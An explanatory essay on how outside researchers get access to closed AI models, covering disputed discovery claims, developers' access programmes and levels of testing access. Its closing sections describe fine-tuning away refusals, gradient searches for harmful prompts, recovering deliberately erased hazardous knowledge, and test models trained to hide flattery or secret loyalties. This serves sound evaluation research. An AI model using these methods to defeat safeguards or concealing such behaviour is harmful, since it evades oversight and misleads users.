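Within a week of publication, after more than 500 people had signed the letter, the developers promised to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. They did so on 11 November 2024. *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (Goddard, 2024) reports that the release was for non-commercial use only and that researchers had to submit a form and wait two or three days for approval to get the weights. *Nature*'s news report, *AI protein-prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open* (Callaway, 2024), accurately described the model as "more open", since access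 was still restricted.

The protest probably worked better than the one in 2020 because DeepMind had fewer reasons to refuse. AlphaFold 3 was not a medical device and was not trained on patients' scans. The company had also released the code for the previous version, so biologists had come to rely on having it.

### What journals and conferences require

*Nature*'s policy is that authors should make code available on reasonable request, but editors can allow exceptions. They made one for AlphaFold 3, even during peer review. In an editorial, *AlphaFold3* (2024), the journal defended its decision to publish the paper. According to an essay in Undark, *Nature* argued that publishing work from private companies spreads knowledge and helps others verify it, and that editors reserve the right to decide whether authors must release all their code. The essayist could not see how anyone would verify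 research without the tools to do so.

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest, accepted the Imagen paper later in 2022. In the 2025 version of its checklist, authors state whether they have provided code and data, and they may answer "no". Reviewers cannot reject a paper just for missing code unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark. But authors are still expected to provide some reasonable way to reproduce or verify the results. For a closed model, they may limit access, for instance to registered users, as long as other researchers have some way to check the work. ICLR, another large conference, encourages authors to add a reproducibility statement but does not require one.

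If NeurIPS strictly enforced its guidance on closed models, Marcus would have most of what he wanted from Google. But the guidance leaves much to reviewers' judgement, and reviewers have little influence once a paper is published.

### Replies to the argument

The supposed duty to let others test a result comes from seeking scientific credit, and a company seeks credit with a preprint containing tables and comparisons as surely as with a journal article. This is a reply to the objection that a preprint binds a company to nothing because anyone may post one and no editor has set any terms. Imagen was still only a preprint when Thrush offered to help test it, but the *Nature* cases suggest that a journal's rules might not have got Thrush any further.

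Fear of misuse is a more serious reason to withhold a model, although withholding it may not prevent misuse for long. The machine-learning researcher who debated Marcus in the comments on his essay noted that the open model Stable Diffusion had appeared only about six months after DALL-E 2 and Imagen. More importantly, the danger comes from letting strangers use the model, so it is a reason to refuse only tests that give them access. As Marcus had pointed out, running Winoground in-house does not.

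The researcher's answer, that no team has time for every benchmark, is partly convincing. Whenever the researcher submitted a paper, at least one reviewer was annoyed that it left out a favourite benchmark. Declining a test is therefore not evidence that a company's model failed it, and a company can't be obliged to run every test it is sent. The answer is a weaker defence of ignoring Thrush, whose benchmark tested the ability Google had advertised. A shortage of staff time is also a reason to let outsiders run the tests themselves.

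Readers can give less weight to a claim that no one has checked, but this is an imperfect substitute for access. Specialists do it routinely, while most people do not know when to. Google's claim about breast screening reached the audiences of BBC News, CBC and CNBC, according to UHN's *Scientists voice concerns call for transparency and reproducibility in AI research*, a statement from the hospital network where Haibe-Kains works. Even specialists cannot tell how much less weight to give a claim, and if they distrust every unchecked claim equally, they will undervalue the true ones. A strict duty of access, however, might well lead some companies to publish less, and one commenter on the Retraction Watch article would rather see them publish with restrictions than keep their advances secret. DeepMind reacted to its critics by releasing more, but that is a single case.

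Scientists also accept results from instruments that few of them can use, but this precedent only supports restricting access to a model, not refusing it entirely. Most astronomers never get time on the James Webb Space Telescope, but any of them may apply. Its observations become public, usually within a year, so others can reanalyse them, and a different telescope can often observe the same galaxy. Imagen, by contrast, was itself the object of study, and no other laboratory had a copy to examine.

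Even after these replies, a company that wants scientific credit for a claim should give someone independent a workable way to test it. This duty is fairly modest, since the company need not release the model or grant every request. Haibe-Kains and colleagues asked for little more when they proposed admitting a few trained investigators.

### Checking an output and checking a claim about the system

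How much access outsiders need to test a published result depends on the claim. Companies often announce a system's output together with a claim about the system itself, and outsiders may be able to check the output thoroughly without learning anything about whether that claim is true.

| Claim | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|
| A new algorithm solves a certain problem quickly | The proof |
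| Certain viruses carry an unusual pattern of DNA | The DNA sequences |
| A model reads mammograms better than radiologists | The model, or its prediction for each case with the correct answer |
| A model predicts how new drugs bind to proteins | Many predictions for molecules of the outsider's choice |
| A model made a discovery without human help | The instructions people gave it, and complete records of its work |

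The clearest example of the difference is Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). In the 3-SAT problem, a computer must find out whether some setting of *n* on-off switches meets every condition in a list, where each condition involves three switches. Trying every setting takes 2^*n* attempts. In 1999, two computer scientists proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that the exponent can never fall below some fixed fraction of *n*. Anthropic's algorithm refutes it, because its running time is 2^o(*n*), meaning that the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of *n* as *n* grows.

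As with the Riemann hypothesis, people can check the algorithm without the unreleased version of Claude that found it. Anthropic published a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. Lean confirms that the proof establishes the theorem as written in the file, and a reader then compares that theorem with the one in the paper. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), Anthropic kept the file with the theorem's statement short to make this comparison easier.

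OpenAI refuted the hypothesis at the same time and also published its manuscript and Lean files, according to *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026). Anyone who reads the files can see that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower running time than its paper does, though still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. On 26 October, Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher, noticed that both companies' Lean proofs counted steps on a theoretical machine, whereas their papers counted them on a model of an ordinary computer. According to Novaknown, he reported checks eleven days later that closed the gap for both companies. He did not need access to either company's unreleased model to do this.

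Anthropic also stated that Claude had found the core algorithm on 16 October with "no human input", after producing 14 million tokens, the word fragments a model writes in. The proof can't confirm this, because it would be the same if a mathematician had suggested the main idea. An outsider would need to see the prompt and the full record of the run. The number of failed attempts also matters, since solving the only problem tried is more impressive than solving one in a thousand. Rerunning the model would be informative only with the same checkpoint, a version saved at a particular point in training, because a later one might have learned the published solution. "No human input" would still need a definition, since somebody presumably chose the problem and gave it to the model.

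Anthropic disclosed more about a project from August 2026, in which Claude agents turned a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in eleven days. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* acknowledges that a person gave occasional high-level instructions and quotes some of them, including the remark that one concept "sounds high priority". A companion report includes extracts from Claude's reasoning. These disclosures are better evidence than a bare assurance, because mathematicians can judge how much help such a remark gives. But Anthropic selected the extracts, and a sceptic would want to read the rest.

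A dispute in biology that autumn concerned the same kind of evidence. On 23 September, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is the bacterial system that modern gene editing relies on, and Claude had noticed similar repeats in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Other biologists can look for the repeats themselves and work out in the laboratory what the enzyme does, which Anthropic did not yet know, but they cannot see how Claude's search went.

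Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's descriptions of Claude's role in the discovery varied. According to the announcement, the scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". The technical report described a search without human intervention, followed by a second phase in which its authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code. The three accounts are compatible if the discovery was complete when the search ended, but whether it was is a matter of interpretation.

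Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had shared unpublished work with Claude. He worried that Anthropic had used this work to train later models. The company replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its molecular biologists could not read them. Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

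The instructions and logs of the roughly 950 agents that carried out the search would show how far people had guided it. To find out what Claude had learned beforehand, an investigator would also have to examine the training data. Anthropic holds both sets of records and could let an independent person read them in confidence without giving anyone access to the model.

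## Answering individual requests compared with running a sign-up process

A developer that agrees to let outside researchers test its model must decide which ones get access. It can answer requests as they arrive, or publish conditions and invite applications. The choice affects the developer's workload. It also affects what the public learns about the model, because the researchers who get access decide which tests to run.

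### How an individual request works

An outsider making an individual request writes to an employee they know, or asks around until somebody volunteers, as Alexander did when he wanted five pictures from Imagen. A message to a general enquiries address may never reach anyone who can run the model.

The employee may then need permission. Sharing an unreleased model usually requires a manager's agreement, and probably a lawyer's or press officer's too if the outsider plans to publish. Anthropic has a similar process for researchers who must break its usage rules to test its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, a researcher who already works closely with an employee can explain the need to them, and the employee then starts an internal approval process. If the request is approved, Anthropic labels the researcher's account to show this. Researchers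 without such a contact can't use this route, but Anthropic encourages people who study ways around its safeguards to apply to its bug bounty programme, which pays for reports of flaws.

Next, an employee runs the test. If the outsider only asks them to run certain prompts, the employee has to choose the model version, the settings and the number of attempts, and will use whatever they consider normal. The outsider also has to trust the employee to send back every output, as Alexander did.

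After an individual request is answered, the outsider has an email and a folder of outputs, and the developer may have logs. Nobody else has a record unless one of them publishes it, and a refused request usually leaves no public trace. An employee could improve on this in a few minutes by sending the outsider a note of the model version, date, settings and number of outputs. Others could then repeat the test while that version stayed in service.

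### What discretion gains and what it distorts

The main advantage of answering individual requests is speed, since a willing employee can run five prompts the same afternoon. Nobody has to design a form, and the developer can agree to an unusual request that no published category would cover.

Granting access as a favour also doesn't commit the developer to anything. Developers seem to value this freedom even when a government asks for access. In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) noted that developers were reportedly reluctant to give the UK's AI Safety Institute early access to models because doing so could set a precedent for other countries.

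The drawback is that access depends heavily on contacts. OpenAI acknowledged that the outsiders it picked to test GPT-4 before release were disproportionately English-speaking academics from the United States, Canada and the UK. Such a group may be excellent at testing a model's chemistry knowledge but miss how it behaves in Tamil. OpenAI has since recruited more widely through a public call for applications.

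Critics may also get less access, which can mislead the public even if every published result is accurate. Suppose outsiders propose 100 tests and the model would pass 40 of them. Employees always predict the results correctly, and they agree to run 30% of the tests they expect the model to pass and 10% of the rest. They run 12 tests that the model passes and 6 that it fails. The public sees the model pass two thirds of its tests, when it would have passed 40% of the full set. If the employees had chosen 18 tests at random, they could have expected about seven passes.

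Employees don't have to intend any of this. They may find it easier to help someone friendly, or to get a manager's approval for a test that is unlikely to embarrass the company. Publishing the number of refusals would at least expose the problem. A reader who knew that 82 of the 100 tests never ran could work out that the model's pass rate on the full set was between 12% and 94%.

Favours also affect what researchers write afterwards. A researcher who may want another favour has a reason to describe the first result kindly or leave out a harsh sentence. This can happen without any threat from the company, and readers can't tell whether it has.

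### Why a favour does not scale

Google could run Alexander's five prompts without deciding how to treat the next person who asked. If it had publicly offered to do the same for others, it would have needed rules about who could apply and a way to choose among applicants.

Free access attracts many applicants. Anthropic's external researcher programme receives thousands of applications a month, sometimes thousands in a single week, and evaluates them on the first Monday of each month. If ten people each spent an eight-hour day on 2,000 applications, each application would get less than two and a half minutes. That is long enough to check that the topic fits and the applicant is a real person, but not to judge whether an experiment is well designed.

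Published conditions also give rejected applicants grounds to ask what they did wrong. Anthropic reserves the right to reject an application for any reason and doesn't reply to unsuccessful applicants. The policy is understandable at that volume, but it gives up much of the benefit of a formal process. Applicants at least know when to stop waiting, which Marcus never did with Google, but they don't learn whether their topic was unsuitable or the credits had run out. Staff could pick one of four or five standard reasons without spending much longer on each case.

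People also come to rely on a sign-up programme. A doctoral student may plan a thesis chapter around a grant and then find the programme closed. OpenAI reopened its programme to applications in February 2025 "after making updates". Closing a published programme is also harder to do unnoticed than ceasing to grant individual requests, which a developer can do without telling anyone.

### How astronomers share the Webb telescope

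The commenter on Marcus's essay wanted scientists to apply for time on a model, as astronomers do for the James Webb Space Telescope, and thought OpenAI had done something similar with DALL-E. Astronomers have had to solve most of the problems that a busy sign-up process creates, so their solutions are worth reviewing.

The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) allocates observing time on the Webb telescope in yearly rounds. For the round that closed on 30 September 2026, STScI invited proposals from American and foreign universities, companies, nonprofits and government agencies. It will announce its selections in March 2027, and observations begin that July, so successful teams wait nine months from the deadline.

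Other scientists screen and rank the proposals. STScI's *JWST Proposal Selection Procedures* explains that panels of researchers from around the world apply set criteria and look out for conflicts of interest. Their committee then recommends a programme to STScI's director, who makes the final allocation. The review is also dual-anonymous, as the astronomy group EURECA (2025) reminded applicants in the previous round. Reviewers and applicants don't know each other's identities, which makes it much harder for an applicant to benefit from a famous name or a friend on the panel.

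STScI divides the hours among projects of different sizes. In the previous round it expected to give about 1,300 of its 8,000 hours to very small projects and about 1,400 to the largest, so neither could crowd out the other. Teams that want more time or got none write a new proposal.

Astronomers most recently requested 138,460 hours of JWST time when about 7,700 were available, according to STScI's *Cheops Guest Observers Opportunity*. That is 18 hours requested for each one available. The ratio was 13 to 1 a year earlier, according to STScI's *Another Record Proposal Submission from JWST Observers*. In that earlier round, reviewers approved 225 of 2,568 general proposals, or 8.8%, as STScI's *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection* reported. STScI needed 552 committee members to choose among them.

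For the latest round, STScI's *JWST New Features and Updates* announced a different way of reviewing small proposals because of the number expected. STScI also keeps a faster route open. According to its *JWST Opportunities and Policies*, astronomers can ask at any time for observing hours that the director awards at his or her discretion. This is close to an individual request, except that everyone knows the route exists and where to send the proposal.

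AI developers couldn't copy the Webb telescope's whole application system, and wouldn't need to. Webb's hours are scarce because there is only one telescope, whereas a developer can run many copies of a model at once. The developer's limits are mostly money, staff and the risk of misuse. For ordinary access, it could accept everyone who meets a reasonable standard, without ranking them against each other. A long application would also make little sense for a small grant. If one applicant in ten receives $1,000, an application is worth $100 on average, which does not justify a week of writing.

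Anonymous review is harder when a model is dangerous, because the developer has to know who is using it. But the developer could have a separate office check applicants' identities and show reviewers only the research plan.

The more important difference is that STScI has little at stake in what an astronomer finds, while an AI developer may lose customers if a researcher publishes an unflattering result about its model. The case for letting outside scientists do the ranking is therefore stronger for AI models than for telescopes.

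### The main programmes for researchers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run standing programmes that help researchers pay for API use. None has a system of outside review comparable to the telescope's.

OpenAI staff check that the applicant and the institution are genuine and that the proposal fits the priorities of the company's Researcher Access Program. These include alignment (whether a model pursues the aims people intend), fairness, misuse and the inner workings of models. OpenAI particularly encourages early-stage researchers and people with little money or institutional support to apply.

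OpenAI reviews applications only four times a year, and successful applicants generally receive their credit four to six weeks after a review ends. A researcher who just misses the March review and applies on 1 April may wait until mid-August, and by then OpenAI may have replaced the model they wanted to study. OpenAI does not extend grants or transfer them when a researcher changes institutions, but anyone who needs more credit can apply again and describe their progress.

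Anthropic's programme is narrower, funding only work on AI safety and alignment that the company considers a high priority. It usually awards $1,000 in credit, and in rare cases more. A research group can apply once and share the credit among its members.

Google's equivalent is the Gemini Academic Program, described in *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*. It offers credits and higher rate limits (caps on how fast an account can send requests). Google lists five areas of particular interest, including evaluation methods and research on neglected diseases, but welcomes proposals from other fields. It states that it grants and removes access at its own discretion. Academics can also apply at any time for credits towards Google's cloud computing services. In its *Application guidelines*, Google asks for a research proposal and a cost estimate, and says it will decide most applications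 within six to eight weeks.

| Programme | Who may apply | Grant | When staff review applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Researcher Access Program | Researchers at academic or research organisations; nonprofits that do research | Up to $1,000 in credits, valid for a year | March, June, September and December |
| Anthropic, External Researcher Access Program | Researchers working on AI safety and alignment | $1,000 in credits, rarely more | First Monday of each month |
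| Google, Gemini Academic Program | Academic staff, researchers and doctoral students | Credits and higher rate limits; no published amount | Monthly |

All three programmes are limited to countries where the company offers its service. The OpenAI and Anthropic grants make access cheaper but don't extend it beyond what customers already get. Anyone in a supported country can open an account and buy the same credit, as Anthropic reminds applicants who find the monthly schedule too slow. Anthropic's programme does not include unreleased models, which the company reserves for a few testing partners. A similar scheme at Google in 2022 would not have helped Marcus or Thrush, because Google was not selling access to Imagen.

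However, a company can take applications for access to unreleased models. In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for API access to forthcoming models, including o3-mini. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) limited researchers to safety research and let the company change or cancel the service.

Developers are more generous to scientists who use their models as tools than to those who study the models' safety. In August 2026 Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced up to $50,000 in credits per project through its AI for Science programme, which is open to any researcher. That maximum is fifty times the standard grant for safety research on the models. Anthropic also opened 10,000 free or discounted places for laboratory teams at academic and nonprofit institutions. OpenAI likewise gives academics free ChatGPT places, with training and hands-on support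 for scientific work, according to R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*.

Part of this gap has an innocent explanation, since a large project in biology or mathematics may need far more computing than a set of test questions. But a developer might also be suspected of favouring such projects because a new enzyme or theorem is good publicity, while a safety researcher may find a fault. It could answer that suspicion by offering safety researchers the same maximum and publishing how much it awarded to each group.

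### From invitation to application at Anthropic

Anthropic has used both routes in a single year for its most capable models. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it chose the users itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project. Most outsiders had no application form, but maintainers of open-source software could request access through a separate programme.

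Inviting the owners of the most widely used software was a defensible way to begin. The model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to repair them before attackers had similar tools. Invitations were a quick way to do that. When Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, it said that a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and that for most it might affect more than 100 million people.

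Invitation could not meet the need Anthropic described in the same announcement, where it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. A week later, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company was working on a more standard process for vetted users but had no clear timeline.

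Anthropic opened the new process on 6 October by expanding its Cyber Verification Program to cover its Mythos models. By the time it released Mythos 5.2 in November, security teams could apply through this programme and biologists through another, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The security programme has three tiers, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Target for a decision |
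|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests and the tools for them | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer because of demand |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

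An independent researcher can now apply for the first tier with a paid account, a passport or similar document and a description of their work. The second tier's requirements are stricter but still specific. A small testing firm without the usual accreditations can qualify if it has been registered for a year, publishes information about its services, employs two certified testers and supplies a recent redacted report or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check for itself, such as an entry in a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough. These rules favour people with formal credentials, but someone who knows nobody at the company can still read them, meet them and apply.

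An organisation that applies for a higher tier but qualifies only for a lower one gets the lower one while the review continues. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but they have no published right to appeal to anyone outside Anthropic. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also listed reasons why an organisation might not get access, such as Anthropic being unable to confirm the applicant's identity or the applicant's main business lying outside defence against cyberattacks. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and about places where somebody could compel an organisation to hand over its access. A published list like this helps applicants judge their chances,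 though it doesn't tell rejected applicants which reason applied to them.

The early invitations still matter under the new system because existing Glasswing members move to the Specialized tier without needing new approval for current models. Anthropic reviews newcomers to that tier in depth, together with the US government. Some existing members may well deserve their place, but they did not have to compete for it under the published rules.

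The programme also has little to offer scientists who want to study Mythos 5.2 itself and measure how reliable or dangerous it is, because its tiers cover the defence and testing of software and networks. These scientists can use Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic describes as the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. This is a great improvement on Mythos Preview, which had no public counterpart. But where Fable's safeguards take effect, mainly in cybersecurity and biology, outsiders can't check Anthropic's scores for Mythos without approval.

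OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its most capable cybersecurity models only to vetted researchers and to government and corporate partners, according to Axios. For biology, it limits its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company.

### Mozilla's 2024 report and the case for an independent selector

When Harrington and Vermeulen finished their report in August 2024, there were fewer programmes and their rules were vaguer. They studied six developers of closed models: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection. They interviewed researchers and read the companies' policies, mostly in March and April of that year. Google and Midjourney had no programme that gave researchers subsidised API access.

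Harrington and Vermeulen concluded that developers acted as gatekeepers and could favour research that matched their own priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. Most applicants had to describe themselves and their plans. Harrington and Vermeulen accepted that the questions were valid, but pointed out that the answers also let a company turn down legitimate work it did not want. In the earlier example with 100 tests, a research plan helps staff predict which tests the model will fail.

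They also drew on a study by Longpre and colleagues, which reported a "strong impression that access to OpenAI employees improves access to their programs". An impression is weak evidence, since people who fail to get a grant may overestimate the role of connections. But only the companies had the figures needed to test it, such as the success rates of applicants with and without a contact at the company. The same study found that companies devoted few resources to selection, which may have contributed to backlogs.

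Harrington and Vermeulen's most ambitious proposal was to take the final decision about access away from developers. An independent body would vet researchers, hand out subsidised credits and authorise deeper access, including access to unreleased models. It could be an existing public agency or an industry-funded organisation. They thought a law might be necessary, like the EU rules that let researchers request data from large online platforms.

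Two earlier designs divide the power to grant access differently. In 2022, Liang and colleagues suggested a review board that would assess research proposals and recommend some to the developer, which could still say no. Under Longpre and colleagues' plan, a developer would give several trusted organisations their own API keys. Each organisation would admit researchers from its network and take responsibility for any misuse.

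The review board would be easier for companies to accept, and a public recommendation would make a refusal awkward, but a determined company could still keep out a critic. Under the second plan, companies could not veto individual researchers. However, organisations answerable for misuse may become as cautious as the companies, and may prefer people they already know. Having several such organisations would help, because a researcher rejected by one could try another.

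One public body, the US National Science Foundation, had already begun to select researchers in a limited way. Through its pilot of the National AI Research Resource, American researchers could apply for donated computing and API credit. OpenAI had given $1.25 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and the effects of AI on society, and Microsoft had given $20 million in computing credits. Anthropic had also donated API credits, but not for research on the safety of models. The foundation could choose among applicants, but the donors still influenced which questions researchers could use the credits to study.

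Several things have improved since the report. Google now has a programme for academics. OpenAI did not reply to unsuccessful applicants in 2024, but now tells applicants that it will email them once it has reviewed their application. Anthropic publishes detailed criteria and target dates for its security programme, even though the programme covers a model it considers dangerous. However, Anthropic's standard grant for safety researchers is still $1,000, as it was in 2024.

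The companies also still decide who gets access. Anthropic selects the recipients of its AI for Science credits at its sole discretion, and its rules bind applicants to its decision. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together private and public organisations might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects of that kind. The closest it has come to this is the Specialized tier, where the US government takes part in reviews. This gives a second institution a say in who gets access, but it doesn't help researchers whom Anthropic has already turned down.

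## How much of a model is opened, and for how long

An approved researcher may get anything from a weekend with a chat window to months of access to a model's inner workings. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Jacob Charnock and four co-authors, divides what a researcher receives into access to the model, information about it and time for testing. The scheme is meant for tests of dangerous abilities, but most of it applies to other research too.

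Generous access of one kind rarely makes up for a lack of another. Testers who can only send prompts may miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, even if they have read all the model's training data. Hundreds of pages of internal reports won't help a tester who has only four days. However, deeper access to the model can partly make up for a short deadline, because it lets testers make some measurements with far fewer runs.

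### From black-box to white-box access

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it turns the text so far into intermediate numbers, called activations, and uses them to compute a probability for every token it might write next. It then picks one, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. The levels of access differ in how much of this process a tester can see and change.

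Testers with black-box access see only a model's outputs, but they can still repeat a question a thousand times and count how often the model gets it right, which Alexander couldn't do with Imagen. They may also get more than a paying customer does. Charnock and colleagues count as black-box access the use of checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the option to turn input and output filters on or off, and the model's chain of thought, which is the working it writes out before its answer. If a model gives a useless reply to a question about breaking into a computer network, a customer can't tell whether it is unable to answer or was trained to refuse. The chain of thought may show which, and the helpful-only version is a more direct test because it isn't trained to refuse.

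Black-box tests show how the system behaves as people will use it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that the same tests work on models of any design. But testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so they can show that a model does something harmful but can't prove that it never will. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^100 possible inputs of just twenty tokens.

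With grey-box access, testers may also see some of the numbers behind the output, including the probability of each token, some activations and the score a filter gave a prompt. They may also change how the model picks among tokens and fine-tune it on their own examples. Fine-tuning is useful when a model has learned to refuse requests, because a little extra training may undo the refusal and reveal the underlying ability.

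With white-box access, testers can see and change everything in the model. They can alter activations while the model runs to learn what a particular group of activations does. They can compute gradients, which show how a small change to each number inside the model would affect the output, and use them to search for a harmful prompt by calculation instead of guesswork. They can also fine-tune the model with their own loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. The developer can run these operations on its own servers and keep the weights there, but each increase in access still gives a careless or dishonest tester more to leak. Charnock and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, no external evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

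### Measuring a behaviour too rare to see

Token probabilities are especially useful for studying rare behaviour, which repeated sampling can easily miss. Suppose a health chatbot answers a certain question with "Stop taking your tablets now" once in 100,000 times. A tester who asks the question 1,000 times has a 99% chance of never seeing that sentence, and can then rule out only rates above about 1 in 330, with 95% confidence. Yet if a million patients ask the question, about ten of them will get the bad advice. More generally, Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a tester who never sees an output can't tell whether its probability is very small or billions of times smaller still.

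A tester who can see log-probabilities, the logarithms of the token probabilities, doesn't have to wait for the model to produce the sentence. The tester gives the model the question followed by the sentence and reads off how probable each word was, given the words before it. In this invented example, each word is one token.

| Word | Probability after the preceding words | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
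| Stop | 1% | −2.0 |
| taking | 10% | −1.0 |
| your | 50% | −0.3 |
| tablets | 20% | −0.7 |
| now | 10% | −1.0 |
| Whole sentence | 0.001% | −5.0 |

Multiplying the five probabilities gives 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. For a long text, this product becomes unmanageably small, so it is convenient to add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The tester has measured the rate in a single pass, without the model ever producing the sentence.

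Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this method for most of their experiments in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, but they warn that the probability of one particular output may differ from that of the behaviour as a whole. The chatbot could give the same advice in many other wordings, so 1 in 100,000 is only a minimum. The method also doesn't suit a model that reasons before it answers, because the probability of the answer then depends on what the model wrote in its chain of thought.

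For tests without such reasoning, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends using token probabilities even when the behaviour is common. Scoring a model by the probability it gives the right answer, instead of by one sampled answer, removes the randomness of sampling. In Miller's example, this cuts the variance of the result by two thirds, as much as tripling the number of questions would.

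In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied longer answers, which can be harmful in countless wordings. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When the models answered each request once, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both gave harmful answers to 1.6% of requests. After 10,000 answers to each request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

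An automated judge marked the answers, and at this scale even rare mistakes matter. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would mark about 63% of requests as having produced harm. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably don't explain most of the increase for Llama.

Few outside researchers could afford three million answers per model. Angell and colleagues therefore changed the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model and corrected for the change. If the altered model was a thousand times as likely as the original to give an answer, that answer counted for a thousandth. This let them estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method requires the probability of each answer under both versions and a way to produce the altered one. Fine-tuning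 is a possible alternative to changing activations, so grey-box access might be enough.

### Whether deeper access finds more

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) compares tests that change only the prompt with tests that change the model. Che, Casper and colleagues used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, forget hazardous biology knowledge. They saved eight versions from each method and added one published by other researchers, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five techniques that worked through the prompt and six that altered activations or weights, and measured the results with a multiple-choice test.

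The better of two fine-tuning techniques matched or beat the best prompt technique on 64 of the 65 models. The forgetting method that Che and colleagues rated highest had cut one model's score from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best prompt technique raised the score to only 28%, so a black-box tester would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but the best technique that altered the model raised it to 66%. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied prompt techniques that most of the team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat these on 60 models.

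Fine-tuning is unlikely to have taught the models the biology from scratch, because the researchers used at most 128 examples and sixteen training steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points.

It is less clear how much the result matters for a closed model that customers can't fine-tune. The knowledge that fine-tuning recovers is a danger in such a model only if someone steals the weights or finds a prompt that also recovers it. Che and colleagues argue that fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what undiscovered prompts could do. Their results support this, but only for versions of one small model.

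In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found less benefit from looking inside a model. They trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess to it. An AI agent investigated each model sixteen times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the behaviour after each investigation. With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. All three were black-box tools that used another model to write many varied prompts, but they needed more than a chat window. One, for example, supplied the opening words of the model's reply.

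Tools that read or changed activations did worse than these three. One meant to make the model more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3%. Such tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models where they helped most. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often neglected a tool or couldn't separate useful evidence from noise, so a skilled human investigator might have learned more from the same access.

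These findings are compatible because Che and colleagues knew which ability they were looking for and had a test for it, while the agent in *AuditBench* had to work out what was wrong. Having many activations to examine doesn't help an investigator much if they can't interpret them.

### Information about the model

Charnock and colleagues list four kinds of information that a developer can give testers, at three levels of detail. The table shows the lowest and highest levels.

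| Subject | Minimal information | Comprehensive information |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Topics and sources left out; risky topics included | Detailed composition; supervised searches of the data |
| Set-up of the product | Hidden instructions; tools the model can use | Design of the software that lets it act as an agent |
| Internal tests | Brief assurances about the results | Full reports and transcripts |
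| Safeguards | A list | Filter thresholds; examples used to teach refusal; direct access to filters |

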